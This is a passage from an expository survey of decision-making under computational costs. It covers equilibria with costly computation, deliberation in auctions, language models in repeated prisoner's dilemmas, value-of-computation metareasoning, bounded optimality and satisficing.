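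In Halpern and Pass's simplified version, the server picks a side in each round and the receiver either guesses it or doesn't try. A right guess gives the receiver 1 and the server −1, a wrong guess does the reverse, and no guess gives both 0. The server tosses a limited number of coins, say 100, and uses the results as the seed for a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that expands a short seed into a much longer sequence. The seed determines the whole sequence, so someone who could try all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds could predict it.

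A generator is secure against a class of programs if none of them can guess its next bit with probability above ½ + ε. If ε is 0.01, the receiver can gain at most 0.02 points per serve, or 2 points in 100 serves. If even a simple predictor costs more than 2 points to run, and trying every seed costs far more, the receiver does best not to try to predict the serves. The server then has no reason to pay for better randomness, so the two programs are in equilibrium. Someone betting on the sequence would face the same costs as the receiver. Efficient generators of this kind exist if certain conjectures are true, for example that factoring products of large primes is hard.

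### When telling everything costs too much

Economists who design auctions and other mechanisms rely on the *revelation principle*. If players can reach an equilibrium by sending messages to a mediator, such as an auctioneer, then another mediator could produce the same outcome in an equilibrium where players truthfully report all their private information and follow the mediator's advice. A designer therefore only needs to consider rules under which everyone reports truthfully.

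This principle fails when reporting is costly. In an example based on one of Halpern and Pass's, two players each receive a number with 1,000 binary digits. The numbers are either identical or agree in at most 9 places. Each player earns 1 for correctly saying whether they are identical, but only if the players keep their messages to ten digits or fewer. Ten digits are enough because numbers that agree in at most 9 places must differ somewhere in their first ten. Each player can therefore send the first ten digits to a mediator, who tells both whether they match. A player who reported all 1,000 would earn nothing, whatever the mediator did with them, so a designer who considered only full and truthful reports would miss the rules that work.

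### Reconsidering partway through

A Nash equilibrium requires each program to be the best choice at the start. Game theorists often use a stricter standard, *sequential equilibrium*, which requires each player's strategy to be optimal at every point the game might reach, given what the player believes there. This normally rules out threats that a player would not carry out.

*Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2019) adapts that solution concept to players who choose programs. A player's knowledge partway through the game depends on the state of its program, so a player who picks a smaller program to save memory is also choosing what to forget.

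In one example, an agent is equally likely to receive the input 0 or 1. A simple program earns 2 on input 0 and 4 on input 1, for an average of 3. A more complex program earns 3 on input 0 and 4 on input 1, minus a computation cost of 0.75 on either input, for an average of 2.75. The agent should therefore choose the simple program. But once it has read a 0, it would prefer the complex program, which earns 2.25 on that input after the cost, compared with 2 for the simple one.

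Halpern and Pass therefore define two versions of sequential equilibrium. In the *ex ante* version, the player commits to a program in advance and considers only changes that leave its cost the same on inputs that never reach the point of change. In the *interim* version, the player can reconsider at each point without that restriction. The simple program is optimal ex ante but not in the interim. The two versions agree if a change affects costs only on inputs that reach the point of change, as with running time.

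If every extra state lowers the player's payoff, every Nash equilibrium is also an ex ante sequential equilibrium, because players will already have removed the states they never use. Some equilibria still rely on empty threats. In another example, Alice can end the game with 1 for each player or pass the move to Bob, who can give both players 3 or both 0. Bob would never choose 0 if he knew that Alice had passed him the move. But if his program always outputs 0 without reading her message, Alice should end the game. No other program then uses less computation than Bob's, and his never reaches a state in which he would regret using it.

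### Paying to think in bargaining and auctions

Players may also have to compute what an outcome is worth to them. In *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, Larson and Sandholm (2000) consider two delivery companies that could save money by pooling their vehicles and orders. Until a deadline, each can use its computing time on its own routes, the other company's routes or joint routes. Computation is free in this model, but time is limited. At the deadline, one company makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for sharing the value of the joint solution.

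If the companies know in advance which of them will make the offer, the company receiving it should work only on its own routes. It can refuse any offer worth less than those routes, so improving them forces the proposer to offer more. If the companies also know how quickly their algorithms improve each solution, the proposer should put all its time into one problem. Suppose the proposer could find a joint solution worth 100 or routes of its own worth 50, and the other company's routes will be worth 40. The proposer should work on the joint problem, offer 40 and keep 60. If the joint solution were worth only 85, the proposer would keep 45, which is less than the 50 from its own routes, so it should work on those and make no deal.

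When the companies make a deal, they don't use the routes the receiving company computed, which served only to improve its bargaining position. If progress is uncertain, the proposer may switch between problems several times, and may even work on the other company's routes to judge how low an offer that company would accept.

In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm study bidders who pay for each step of computation. They find that when computing their own values is costly and the results are uncertain, bidders may pay to work out what the item is worth to a rival. This can happen in a *Vickrey auction*, where the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays the second-highest bid, and in an *English auction*, where the price rises openly until one bidder is left. Bidders who already know their own values have no reason to investigate their rivals in either auction.

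In a made-up example, the price in an English auction has reached 40. A bidder's own value is equally likely to be 80 or 10, and finding out which costs 4. The only rival's value is 100 with probability 0.6 and 40 otherwise, and finding that out costs 1. If the bidder works out its own value at once, it pays 4 for a 20 percent chance of gaining 40, so its expected profit is 4. If it investigates the rival first, it pays 1 and can drop out if the rival's value is 100. Otherwise it pays the 4 and has an even chance of gaining 40. The expected profit from this plan is −1 + 0.4 × (20 − 4) = 5.4. Bidding on without computing anything has an expected profit of 2.

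Larson and Sandholm compare costly computation with computation that is free up to a deadline. With free computation up to a deadline, bidders in single-item Vickrey and English auctions do not compute their rivals' values in equilibrium. Charging for computation and limiting it can lead a single agent to the same program, but bidders in these auctions behave differently in the two cases.

Better auction rules can't fully prevent the waste. In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm prove that no mechanism whose outcome depends on what the participants do can have three properties at once: it leaves the computing to the participants, it gives them no reason to compute each other's preferences, and it never leads them to rule out another participant's true preferences. Larson and Sandholm also proposed a "miscomputing ratio", which distinguishes the harm caused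 by selfish choices about what to compute from the harm caused by selfish bidding.

### Language models in repeated games

Halpern and Pass suggest testing their explanation of cooperation by giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If the counter changes how they play, remembering the round number may be costly. Several experiments with language models in 2026 are relevant, but none compared the same model with and without a counter or penalised it for using memory.

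In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, most of them for ten rounds. The prompt gave the total number of rounds and the full history, so keeping count took almost no computation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, as the theory predicts for a player who loses no payoff by using memory and whose opponent plays tit for tat. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round, which is close to the backward induction solution of never cooperating.

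Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. The effort of counting rounds can't explain this, because the prompt included the count. Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction here. Overall, it cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after a defection, which is close to tit for tat. Its opponents included programs that always defect, so the decline from nearly full cooperation in the first round may be mostly retaliation.

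Smaller models seem to ignore the end of the game even when they can identify it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters could identify the last round but still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested. This looks more like a player that doesn't have the right program to choose from than one saving on memory.

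In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in which the prompt showed the current round but not the total. Average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent to the end. Halpern and Pass would expect this of players who can't tell which round is the last, but standard theory also allows cooperation when players don't know when the game will end, so the result doesn't support a cost of memory in particular.

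In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of previous rounds shown in models' prompts from 0 to 80. Seven models played four games for up to 500 rounds. With no history, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 3 to 82 percent across models. With one round, which is all that tit for tat needs, every model cooperated at least 99 percent of the time. Five of the seven still did so with 80 rounds, but GPT-OSS-20B fell to 21 percent. Cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

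More memory often reduced cooperation, as it does in Halpern and Pass's model, but for a different reason. Each round had a 99 percent chance of leading to another, so the language models had no known last round to exploit. Instead, old defections seem to have kept retaliation going. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in one game with invented records of cooperation, the models cooperated much more. Longer memory also lowered the players' own rewards. In the same game, Gemma-3-12B's total fell from 8.59 with two rounds of history to 5.19 with 80.

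Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds of history cooperated 100 percent of the time when it answered directly and 7 percent of the time when it reasoned first. So extra computation was sometimes harmful even before counting its cost. A theory in which computation is costly but players choose the best program for the game doesn't predict this.

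These results may not carry over to newer models. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50 to 1.5 percent across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8 to 57 percent across Google's Flash models. Prompt wording may also matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checking its effect and includes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that varies the persona, the instructions and the format of the history while keeping the payoffs fixed. Affonso planned similar checks but did not run them at scale. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between Gemini's defection in a known last round and the steady cooperation in the 15-round game comes from knowing when the game ends, and how much from the models and prompts.

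## Deciding which computations are worth doing

Halpern and Pass's agent chooses its whole program before it starts. An agent already partway through a problem only has to decide whether to stop and act or do another calculation, and if so, which one. Reasoning about this decision is called *metareasoning*. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed in 1968 that an agent should value a computation by how much it expects the result to improve its choice. Good wanted to use this idea in chess programs. Eric Horvitz, and Russell and Wefald, turned it into working methods in the late 1980s.

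### The value of a computation

The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the final decision from a computation, minus its cost. For a computation *k* after which the agent will act,

VOC(*k*) = E[max EU(*a* given *r*)] − max EU(*a*) − cost(*k*),

where *r* is the result of the computation, both maxima are over the available actions, and the outer expectation averages over the possible results. It resembles Halpern and Pass's value of computational information, but it compares actions instead of programs and deducts the cost.

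Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. B is worth 8 on average, so without checking, the agent takes A. If it could check B's value first, it would take B when B is worth 16 and A otherwise, for an expected payoff of ½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13. The check raises the expected payoff by 3, so it is worth doing if it uses resources worth less than 3.

If A were worth 16 or more, the check would be worthless, because no result could make B the better choice. The check's value would be highest, at 4, if A were worth 8, when the agent would have no preference between A and B.

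A less reliable check is worth less. If it is right 75 percent of the time, a favourable result raises B's expected value to 12, and the check is worth 1. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, a favourable result raises B's expected value to 9.6, which is still less than A's. The agent would take A whatever the result, so the check is worth nothing.

In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz separates a computation's benefit to the decision from its drawbacks, such as the harm done by delay. When delay does enough harm, an approximation can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even if the agent knows the approximation is imperfect.

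*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program has to advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is ventilated unnecessarily, she may face a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and goes untreated, her heart may stop. Ventilation is therefore the better choice only if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold.

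Computing this probability exactly can take too long, so the program computes an upper and a lower bound and narrows the gap between them. In a typical case, the gap halved about every 36 seconds. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the bounds after 72 seconds are 0.5 and 0.75. More computation would make the probability more precise but couldn't change the advice, so the program should stop and recommend the ventilator. Horvitz and colleagues found that the estimate could cross the threshold well before the program had the exact answer.

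### Metareasoning as a sequential decision problem

The formula above assumes that the agent acts straight after the computation. In general, one result may make another computation worthwhile, so the agent has to plan a sequence. Hay and colleagues describe this as a decision problem in its own right:

- The state is the list of results the agent has so far.
- The available moves are the computations it could do next, plus stopping.
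- Each computation costs *c*.
- Stopping pays μ(*s*), the expected utility of the option that looks best in state *s*.

The value of being in state *s* is then

V(*s*) = max{μ(*s*), max over *k* of [−*c* + Σ P(*r* | *s*, *k*) V(*s*, *r*)]},

where the sum runs over the possible results *r* of computation *k*, and (*s*, *r*) is the state after adding that result to the list. The agent should stop when μ(*s*) is at least as large as the second term. The full value of a computation is what the agent gains by doing it and then continuing in the best way, compared with stopping now.

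Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. In the example with A and B, perfect information is worth 3, so if each computation costs 0.5, the agent should do no more than six on average.

On a particular occasion, though, the best policy can use more computation than the decision is worth. In one of their examples, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the uncertain option any number of times before choosing. A success adds 1 to its utility, and each simulation subtracts 0.005. The best policy is to keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average.

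Perfect information would be worth about 0.083 here, less than the cost of 17 simulations. But an agent that has seen nine successes and nine failures should still continue, because the 0.09 it has spent is gone and its evidence is as evenly balanced as it was at the start, when simulating was worthwhile.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

Planning every possible sequence of computations is usually too much work. Evaluating each computation as if it were the last is easier, but it can lead to very poor choices.

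Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is worth 18 if two independent conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding, so B is worth 4.5 on average. Each check tests one condition. A favourable first check raises B's expected value to 9, which is still less than 10, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0. No single check can change the choice, so an agent that looks one step ahead takes A immediately.

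An agent that plans further ahead checks one condition, and checks the other only if the first holds. It takes B if both hold and A otherwise. It therefore takes B a quarter of the time, and its expected payoff before costs is ¼ × 18 + ¾ × 10 = 12. It always makes the first check and needs the second only half the time, so its expected gain over taking A without checking is 2 − 1.5*c*. Checking is worthwhile if each check costs less than about 1.33.

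Hay and colleagues prove that whenever one-step lookahead favours another computation, the best policy also does one, though not necessarily the same one. They also prove that stopping is right if one-step lookahead would stop in the current state and in every state the agent could still reach. The example doesn't meet this condition, because after one favourable check the second is worth 4 − *c* and one-step lookahead would do it.

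An agent also can't reliably decide what to investigate by scoring each option separately and picking the highest score, because the value of investigating an option depends on the others. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out the value of either costs 0.2. With only these two options, the agent should investigate option 1. If there is also a third option that is certain to be worth 1, the agent should start with option 2, because it can take the third option if option 2 turns out to be worth 0.25.

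### Stopping rules and approximations

Deciding exactly which computations are worth doing is impractical for most real problems. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that dividing a limited amount of thinking time among several options is NP-hard, even when evaluating each option is very simple, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The agent also has to account for the effort of metareasoning itself, which brings back the regress problem. In practice, programs use approximations that need little computation.

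Russell and Wefald's rule is to keep doing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive value, and then to act. They evaluated each computation as if it were the last. For a computation about a move that currently looks second-best or worse, the expected benefit is

∫ *p*(*x*)(*x* − α) d*x*, taken over *x* above α,

where α is the value of the current best move and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the other move's new estimated value. Only estimates above α count, since only they would change the choice. In the first example above, B has a one in two chance of beating A by 6, which gives 3.

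Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the one-step assumption "untenable in general", but their program for the board game Othello still beat a standard one. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990) reports how an improved version played against alpha-beta search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that can't affect the choice. When alpha-beta looked six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions, roughly a sixtieth of alpha-beta's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show which program played better.

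Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" rule, which can look any number of steps ahead but considers computations about only one option at a time. It solves the problem with two conditions because both checks are about option B. In their tests with 25 options, it clearly outperformed the other rules. One-step lookahead soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

Hay and colleagues also applied the value of computation to Go programs, which choose a move by simulating many games. The standard rule for choosing what to simulate next came from the study of slot machines, where every trial wins or loses money, so a player should avoid machines that look bad. A simulation takes the same amount of computation whether the simulated move is good or bad, so a Go program should test poor-looking moves more often than the standard rule does. Hay and colleagues' program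 chose simulations by their estimated value, stopped when that value was too low, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9 × 9 board, it won up to 64 percent of its games against a program using the standard rule.

Other programs learn when to compute. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes a method for estimating the value of the information a computation can lead to. This value lies between what the agent would gain from one step of computation and what it would gain from perfect information, both of which are easier to estimate. The method learns from experience how to combine such estimates.

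Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, trained a controller to decide when a simulated robot should plan as it crosses a radioactive area. The robot absorbs radiation while it plans as well as while it moves. In one run, it planned for a while at the start, then planned for longer once it reached a spot with little radiation. A controller that looked only one planning step ahead couldn't take into account that the robot would absorb less radiation if it planned elsewhere. Its excess cost, meaning the cost above that of a perfect plan that required no computation, was 2.4 times that of the learned controller. In a racing task where an obstacle might block the nearer finish line, its excess cost was 37 percent higher. But the learned controller needed 10,000 practice problems similar to the ones it would face.

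Developers can use the same principle to train a language model. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards written reasoning. The reward is the increase in the log probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. If the penalty is 0.001 per token, reasoning that doubles the probability earns a positive reward only if it uses fewer than about 690 tokens. Models trained this way learned to reason briefly about easy problems and longer about hard ones.

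Psychologists also use metareasoning to model human thought, in an approach called *resource-rational analysis*. For example, they explain the feeling of knowing a name that one can't recall as a signal of whether it is worth searching memory for longer.

### When extra computation makes the choice worse

According to the classical theory, a computation can't make an agent's decision worse on average before its cost is counted. The agent could always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. In symbols,

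E[max EU(*a* given *r*)] ≥ max EU(*a*),

because picking the best action separately for each result is at least as good as picking one action for all of them.

*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this fails for some language-model agents. The study tested three small open models in six environments. At each step, the agent could take the action it first proposed or do extra computation. In four of the environments, the extra computation consisted of simulating each of its top five actions five times, up to three steps ahead, and taking the one with the highest average score. In the coding and shopping tasks, the agent generated three complete programs or action sequences and tried them out.

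These are the results for the model Qwen3-4B in five of the environments:

| Task | Success with no extra computation | Success with extra computation at every step | Token use compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 49.0% | 97.0% | 10.6 times |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 7.2% | 43.0% | 5.6 times |
| Text adventure (TWExpress) | 67.5% | 99.3% | 2.2 times |
| Programming (APPS) | 60.5% | 79.5% | 3.7 times |
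| Crafting items (Plancraft) | 29.8% | 22.8% | 6.1 times |

Extra computation also helped in the sixth, a fact-checking task called FEVER, though the paper gives two different figures for how much. In Plancraft, the agent with extra computation used six times as many tokens and succeeded less often. Li and colleagues also tried seven methods, including their own, for deciding when to use the extra computation, and all of them did worse in Plancraft than never using it.

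The assumption that the agent can ignore the result fails here. Li and colleagues point out that these agents take whichever action the evaluator scores highest and have no separate way to judge whether the scores are any good. The 60 percent reliable check from earlier shows how this can make an agent's choices worse. An agent that weighs the result properly always takes A and gets 10. An agent that has to follow the check takes B after a favourable result, when B is worth 9.6, and A otherwise, so it averages 9.8 and does worse by checking, even if the check uses no computation.

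Being able to ignore a result is also not enough if the agent misjudges how reliable the result is, because the expectations in the inequality use the agent's own probabilities. If the agent believed that the 60 percent check was right 90 percent of the time, it would choose to follow the check and still average 9.8.

A common remedy is to compute more only when the model's uncertainty is high. Li and colleagues measured uncertainty by how widely the model's probabilities were spread over possible next tokens. They found that higher uncertainty went with a larger benefit from extra computation in some settings and a smaller one in others. On FEVER, the correlation between uncertainty and benefit was −0.16 for Phi-3.5 and +0.43 for Llama-3.1. Li and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may be high because the model has several good options, which simulation can compare, or because it lacks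 information it needs, in which case the simulations lack it too.

Li and colleagues' own method learns the direction for each model and task. During 50 practice episodes, it uses the extra computation at random steps and records whether the resulting action beats the one the model first proposed. It then fits a simple statistical rule to predict when the extra computation will improve the action. The method had the highest success rate of the seven methods in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and environment. When they reversed the rule for Qwen3-4B, success on HotpotQA fell from 95.2 to 58.2 percent, which was still better than with no extra computation. On FEVER it fell from 49.8 to 13.0 percent, below the 37.0 percent the agent achieved with no extra computation.

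Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy when there is no separate evaluator. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that models sometimes reach a correct answer and then abandon it as they continue to reason. Stopping the models when they showed signs of doing this kept 97 percent of their peak accuracy with 60 percent of the computation.

More capable agents may be better at discarding bad results. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent that explicitly decides what to compute next outperformed agents without this step in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. Its judgments of its own work were also more reliable than the confidence reported by the workers that produced it. An agent that can tell bad results from good ones is closer to the agent in the classical theory, which loses only the resources it used when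 a computation turns out to be useless.

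## Choosing the best program for the machine, or settling for good enough

Deciding how long to think also takes effort. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, describes the economist John Conlisk's version of this problem. Suppose an agent has a problem *P*, such as choosing a pension plan. Once it accounts for the effort of thinking, it has a larger problem, *F*(*P*), which includes deciding how much to think about *P*. But working on *F*(*P*) takes effort too, so the agent should instead solve *F*(*F*(*P*)), and so on without end.

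Most theories account for only one level of computation and assume that this is close enough. In Halpern and Pass's model, for example, the agent's utility takes into account the computation used to run a program, but not the computation used to choose it.

### Following the regress to its limit

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, asked whether the regress can end. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or a second option, which pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent could also test the number first. It may not know how long a test would take, so it could begin by reading a book about algorithms. Each way of reducing its uncertainty is another option that it may be uncertain about.

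Lipman starts with the set of actions, *D*₀, and a set of states, *S*₀, that represents the agent's uncertainty about them. Some of these states may be logically impossible, as in Halpern and Pass's model. The next set of options, *D*₁ = *D*(*S*₀), contains every procedure that does some computation about *S*₀ and then acts. The agent's uncertainty about these procedures requires a larger set of states, *S*₁, which leads to *D*₂ = *D*(*S*₁), and so on. The regress ends if the process reaches options *D* and states *S* for which

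*D* = *D*(*S*).

At that point, the agent's options already include every way of resolving its uncertainty, and *S* includes its uncertainty about all of them.

Lipman proved that the process always reaches such a point if there is a limit, which may be infinite, on how much a single computation can reveal. The construction generally has to continue beyond all the finite levels (1, 2, 3 and so on), because a procedure that computes something about every finite level in turn doesn't belong to any of them. The theorist carries out this construction, while the agent just takes the option it thinks is best.

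This answers Savage's worry that accounting for the effort of thinking might lead to paradox, but it doesn't determine how long an agent should think. The proof doesn't show how to find *D* and *S*, and it takes the agent's view of its options as given, however mistaken. An agent wrongly convinced that the 500-digit number is prime takes the $100 and still counts as choosing optimally.

Thorstad (2022) objects in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* that problems this far up the hierarchy have little to do with the ones limited agents face. Each further level takes much more computation to solve, and the benefits soon shrink.

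### Judging the program instead of the decision

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by asking which program an agent should have, not which computation it should do next. A program has *bounded optimality* if it does at least as well as any other program that can run on the same machine in the same environments. In symbols, the best program is

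*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), taken over all programs *l* that run on *M*,

where *M* is the machine and **E** is a set of environments with a probability *p*(*E*) for each. The value of a program is its average result,

*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*E*) × *U*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

where *U*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the utility of everything that happens when *M* runs *l* in environment *E*.

Unlike Halpern and Pass's formula, this one has no separate term for computation. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so a slow program acts late and does worse. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move in principle, but in a tournament it would lose on time.

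A program that spends time deciding how long to think is one more program on the list, and any delay this causes lowers its score, so the regress doesn't arise inside the definition. A best program must also exist, because a computer can hold only a finite number of different programs. With 8 megabytes of memory, that number is 2^(2²⁶), which has about 20 million digits. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) says he wanted a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution. He argues that, for a limited system, it makes sense to ask which program would do best on average, but not which action is rational.

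### Sorting mail before the next letter arrives

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their postal codes. It has to act before the next letter arrives, and it can send a letter it hasn't read to a reject bin. Its program is a list of rules, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected payoff from following its recommendation. The machine runs the rules in order. When the next letter arrives, or when the list ends, it follows the highest-quality rule it has completed.

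Suppose a machine has three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine always has exactly 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second rule. If there is no deadline but each second subtracts 0.05 from the payoff, the best program runs only the 7-second rule, for a net payoff of 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35.

If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second rule finishes in time only 30 percent of the time and is worth 0.21. The 5-second rule finishes half the time and is worth 0.25. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule produces a result of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7, so its value is

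0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The sequence is worth the same as the 5-second rule alone, and no program does better. If the quality of the quick rule were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the sequence would be worth 0.30, more than any single rule. So when the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to compute a rough answer first.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 networks, each taking between 1 and 40 seconds to run. The 1-second network read 59 percent of the codes correctly, and the 3-second network read 93 percent. The sorter did best when letters arrived every 10 seconds on average. At that rate, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware, because it rejected fewer letters. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

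Some best sequence always orders its rules by increasing quality, but with 40 networks there are still about a trillion such sequences. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm builds the best sequence from shorter ones in only about 1.3 million steps. This works because each program is a list of ready-made rules with known speeds and qualities, a simple structure that most real programs lack.

### Allowing for a faster machine

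The strict definition is hard to use for larger problems, and a small change in the machine may change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program *l* has it if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ for which

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*) for every program *l*′ and every *n* > *n*₀.

Here *n* measures how complex an environment is, *V*\* is a program's worst result in any environment of that complexity, and *kM* is a machine *k* times as fast as *M*. The program needs only a machine that is faster by a constant factor to match every rival in all sufficiently complex environments. Computer scientists make the same allowance when they ignore constant factors in comparing how algorithms' running times grow with input size.

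With this allowance, a single program can handle many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best ones for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. If a rival needs *t* seconds, the first deadline long enough for it is shorter than 2*t*, and all the deadlines up to that one add up to less than 4*t*. A machine four times as fast can therefore run all these programs within *t* seconds. To know when to stop, the combined program still needs either something that announces the deadline or a quality level, set by the designer, at which it should act.

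The allowance can be too large. If *k* is 1,000, a program that takes almost three hours to do what another does in ten seconds could still qualify. Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied with such programs unless *k* were enormous, but they don't set a limit.

### What the designer has to know

In bounded optimality, the designer finds the best program for the machine and the agent only runs it. This makes sense when the agent will face many similar decisions, since the designer does the work once. But Das points out that the designer still has to do that work, and he raises two objections.

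A program can be best only for a particular set of expected problems, and it's unclear where that set should come from. Das imagines an agent called Mary who has to predict the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from numerical data. She scores 1 for each right prediction and learns the answer after each one. Updating her beliefs fully by the rules of probability would take too much computation. She could use one of several well-known learning algorithms, but none is clearly best across all domains. Even an exact statement of her computing limits doesn't determine which one she should use.

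Das also objects that finding the best program is itself intractable for almost any realistic problem. Even if a designer came across the best program, proving that no other program was better might be impossible.

He replies that designers should, like engineers, test programs on problems as close as possible to those the agent will meet in the real world, and use the best program anyone has found so far. His standard is the program we would choose if we had to let it make our own decisions in that area. For an agent that manages someone's investments and pays the mortgage, that is the program we would trust with our own money.

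These replies make bounded optimality usable but also weaken it. Russell and Subramanian could prove that no sequence of the available rules would sort mail better than theirs. But a program that has beaten every known rival may still be far from the best possible one, and the tests can't show how far. Realistic tests also use past problems, so they can't fully resolve the objection about expected problems.

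Das adds that an agent with many tasks must divide its memory and computing time among them. The best program overall may therefore not be the best at any single task, so a poor result on one task doesn't show that the design is bad.

### Training a neural network as a search for the program

Training resembles the search that bounded optimality calls for. The developer chooses the network's size, which sets how much it computes at each step. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to improve its average score on a large set of examples. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the network's structure is part of the machine, the weights are the program, and the examples stand in for the environments.

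Russell and Subramanian prove that learning can get close to the best program in their simple setting. Suppose a learning algorithm finds one rule for each running time, each rule is at most ε worse than the best rule with that running time, and the estimates of the rules' qualities are off by at most *e*. Then the sequence of learned rules with the highest estimated quality is at most ε + 2*e* worse than the true optimum. The error *e* counts twice because the estimate may be too high for the chosen sequence and too low for a better one.

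The theorem assumes that the learning algorithm almost always finds a rule close to the best one of its kind. Training a large network doesn't guarantee this. It improves the weights in small steps and may end with weights far from the best.

The training score may also differ from the utility in the definition. When a language model is trained to predict text, its score doesn't account for the time or tokens a user will later need. Developers can add a penalty for each token, as De Sabbata and colleagues did, but then they have to decide how much accuracy to give up to save a token. Training also determines only part of an agent's program, since people usually write the instructions and choose the tools and retry rules.

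The theorem also requires future problems to come from the same distribution as the training problems. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that this is too restrictive, because what an agent learns may change the situations it later meets. A mail sorter doesn't affect people's handwriting, but a trading program that learns to exploit a pattern in prices may make the pattern disappear. An agent that keeps learning while it works may have no stable best program, and would then have to rewrite itself as its program became obsolete.

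### Settling for good enough

Bounded optimality still requires someone to optimise, and the alternative is to stop optimising at some point. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the question of when an agent has thought enough to act "Hamlet's problem", and avoids the regress by accepting a less than optimal choice at the highest level of reasoning. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes that the economist Roy Radner distinguished models that add computation costs to standard optimisation from models that depart from it more strongly, as this approach does.

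The best-known departure from optimizing is *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard. Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards any price of at least $15,000 as satisfactory. A seller who rates offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory gains nothing by looking further after a satisfactory one, so the seller doesn't have to estimate what another offer would be worth or what waiting for it would cost.

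Simon considers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replies that offers may come one at a time, so the seller must accept or reject each before seeing the next. Treating all good prices as equal may also be a reasonable simplification if extra money matters much less beyond a certain point.

Satisficing can save a great deal of computation. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position instead of rating every position on a scale. In each, he had to examine fewer than 100 of about 10²⁴ lines of play.

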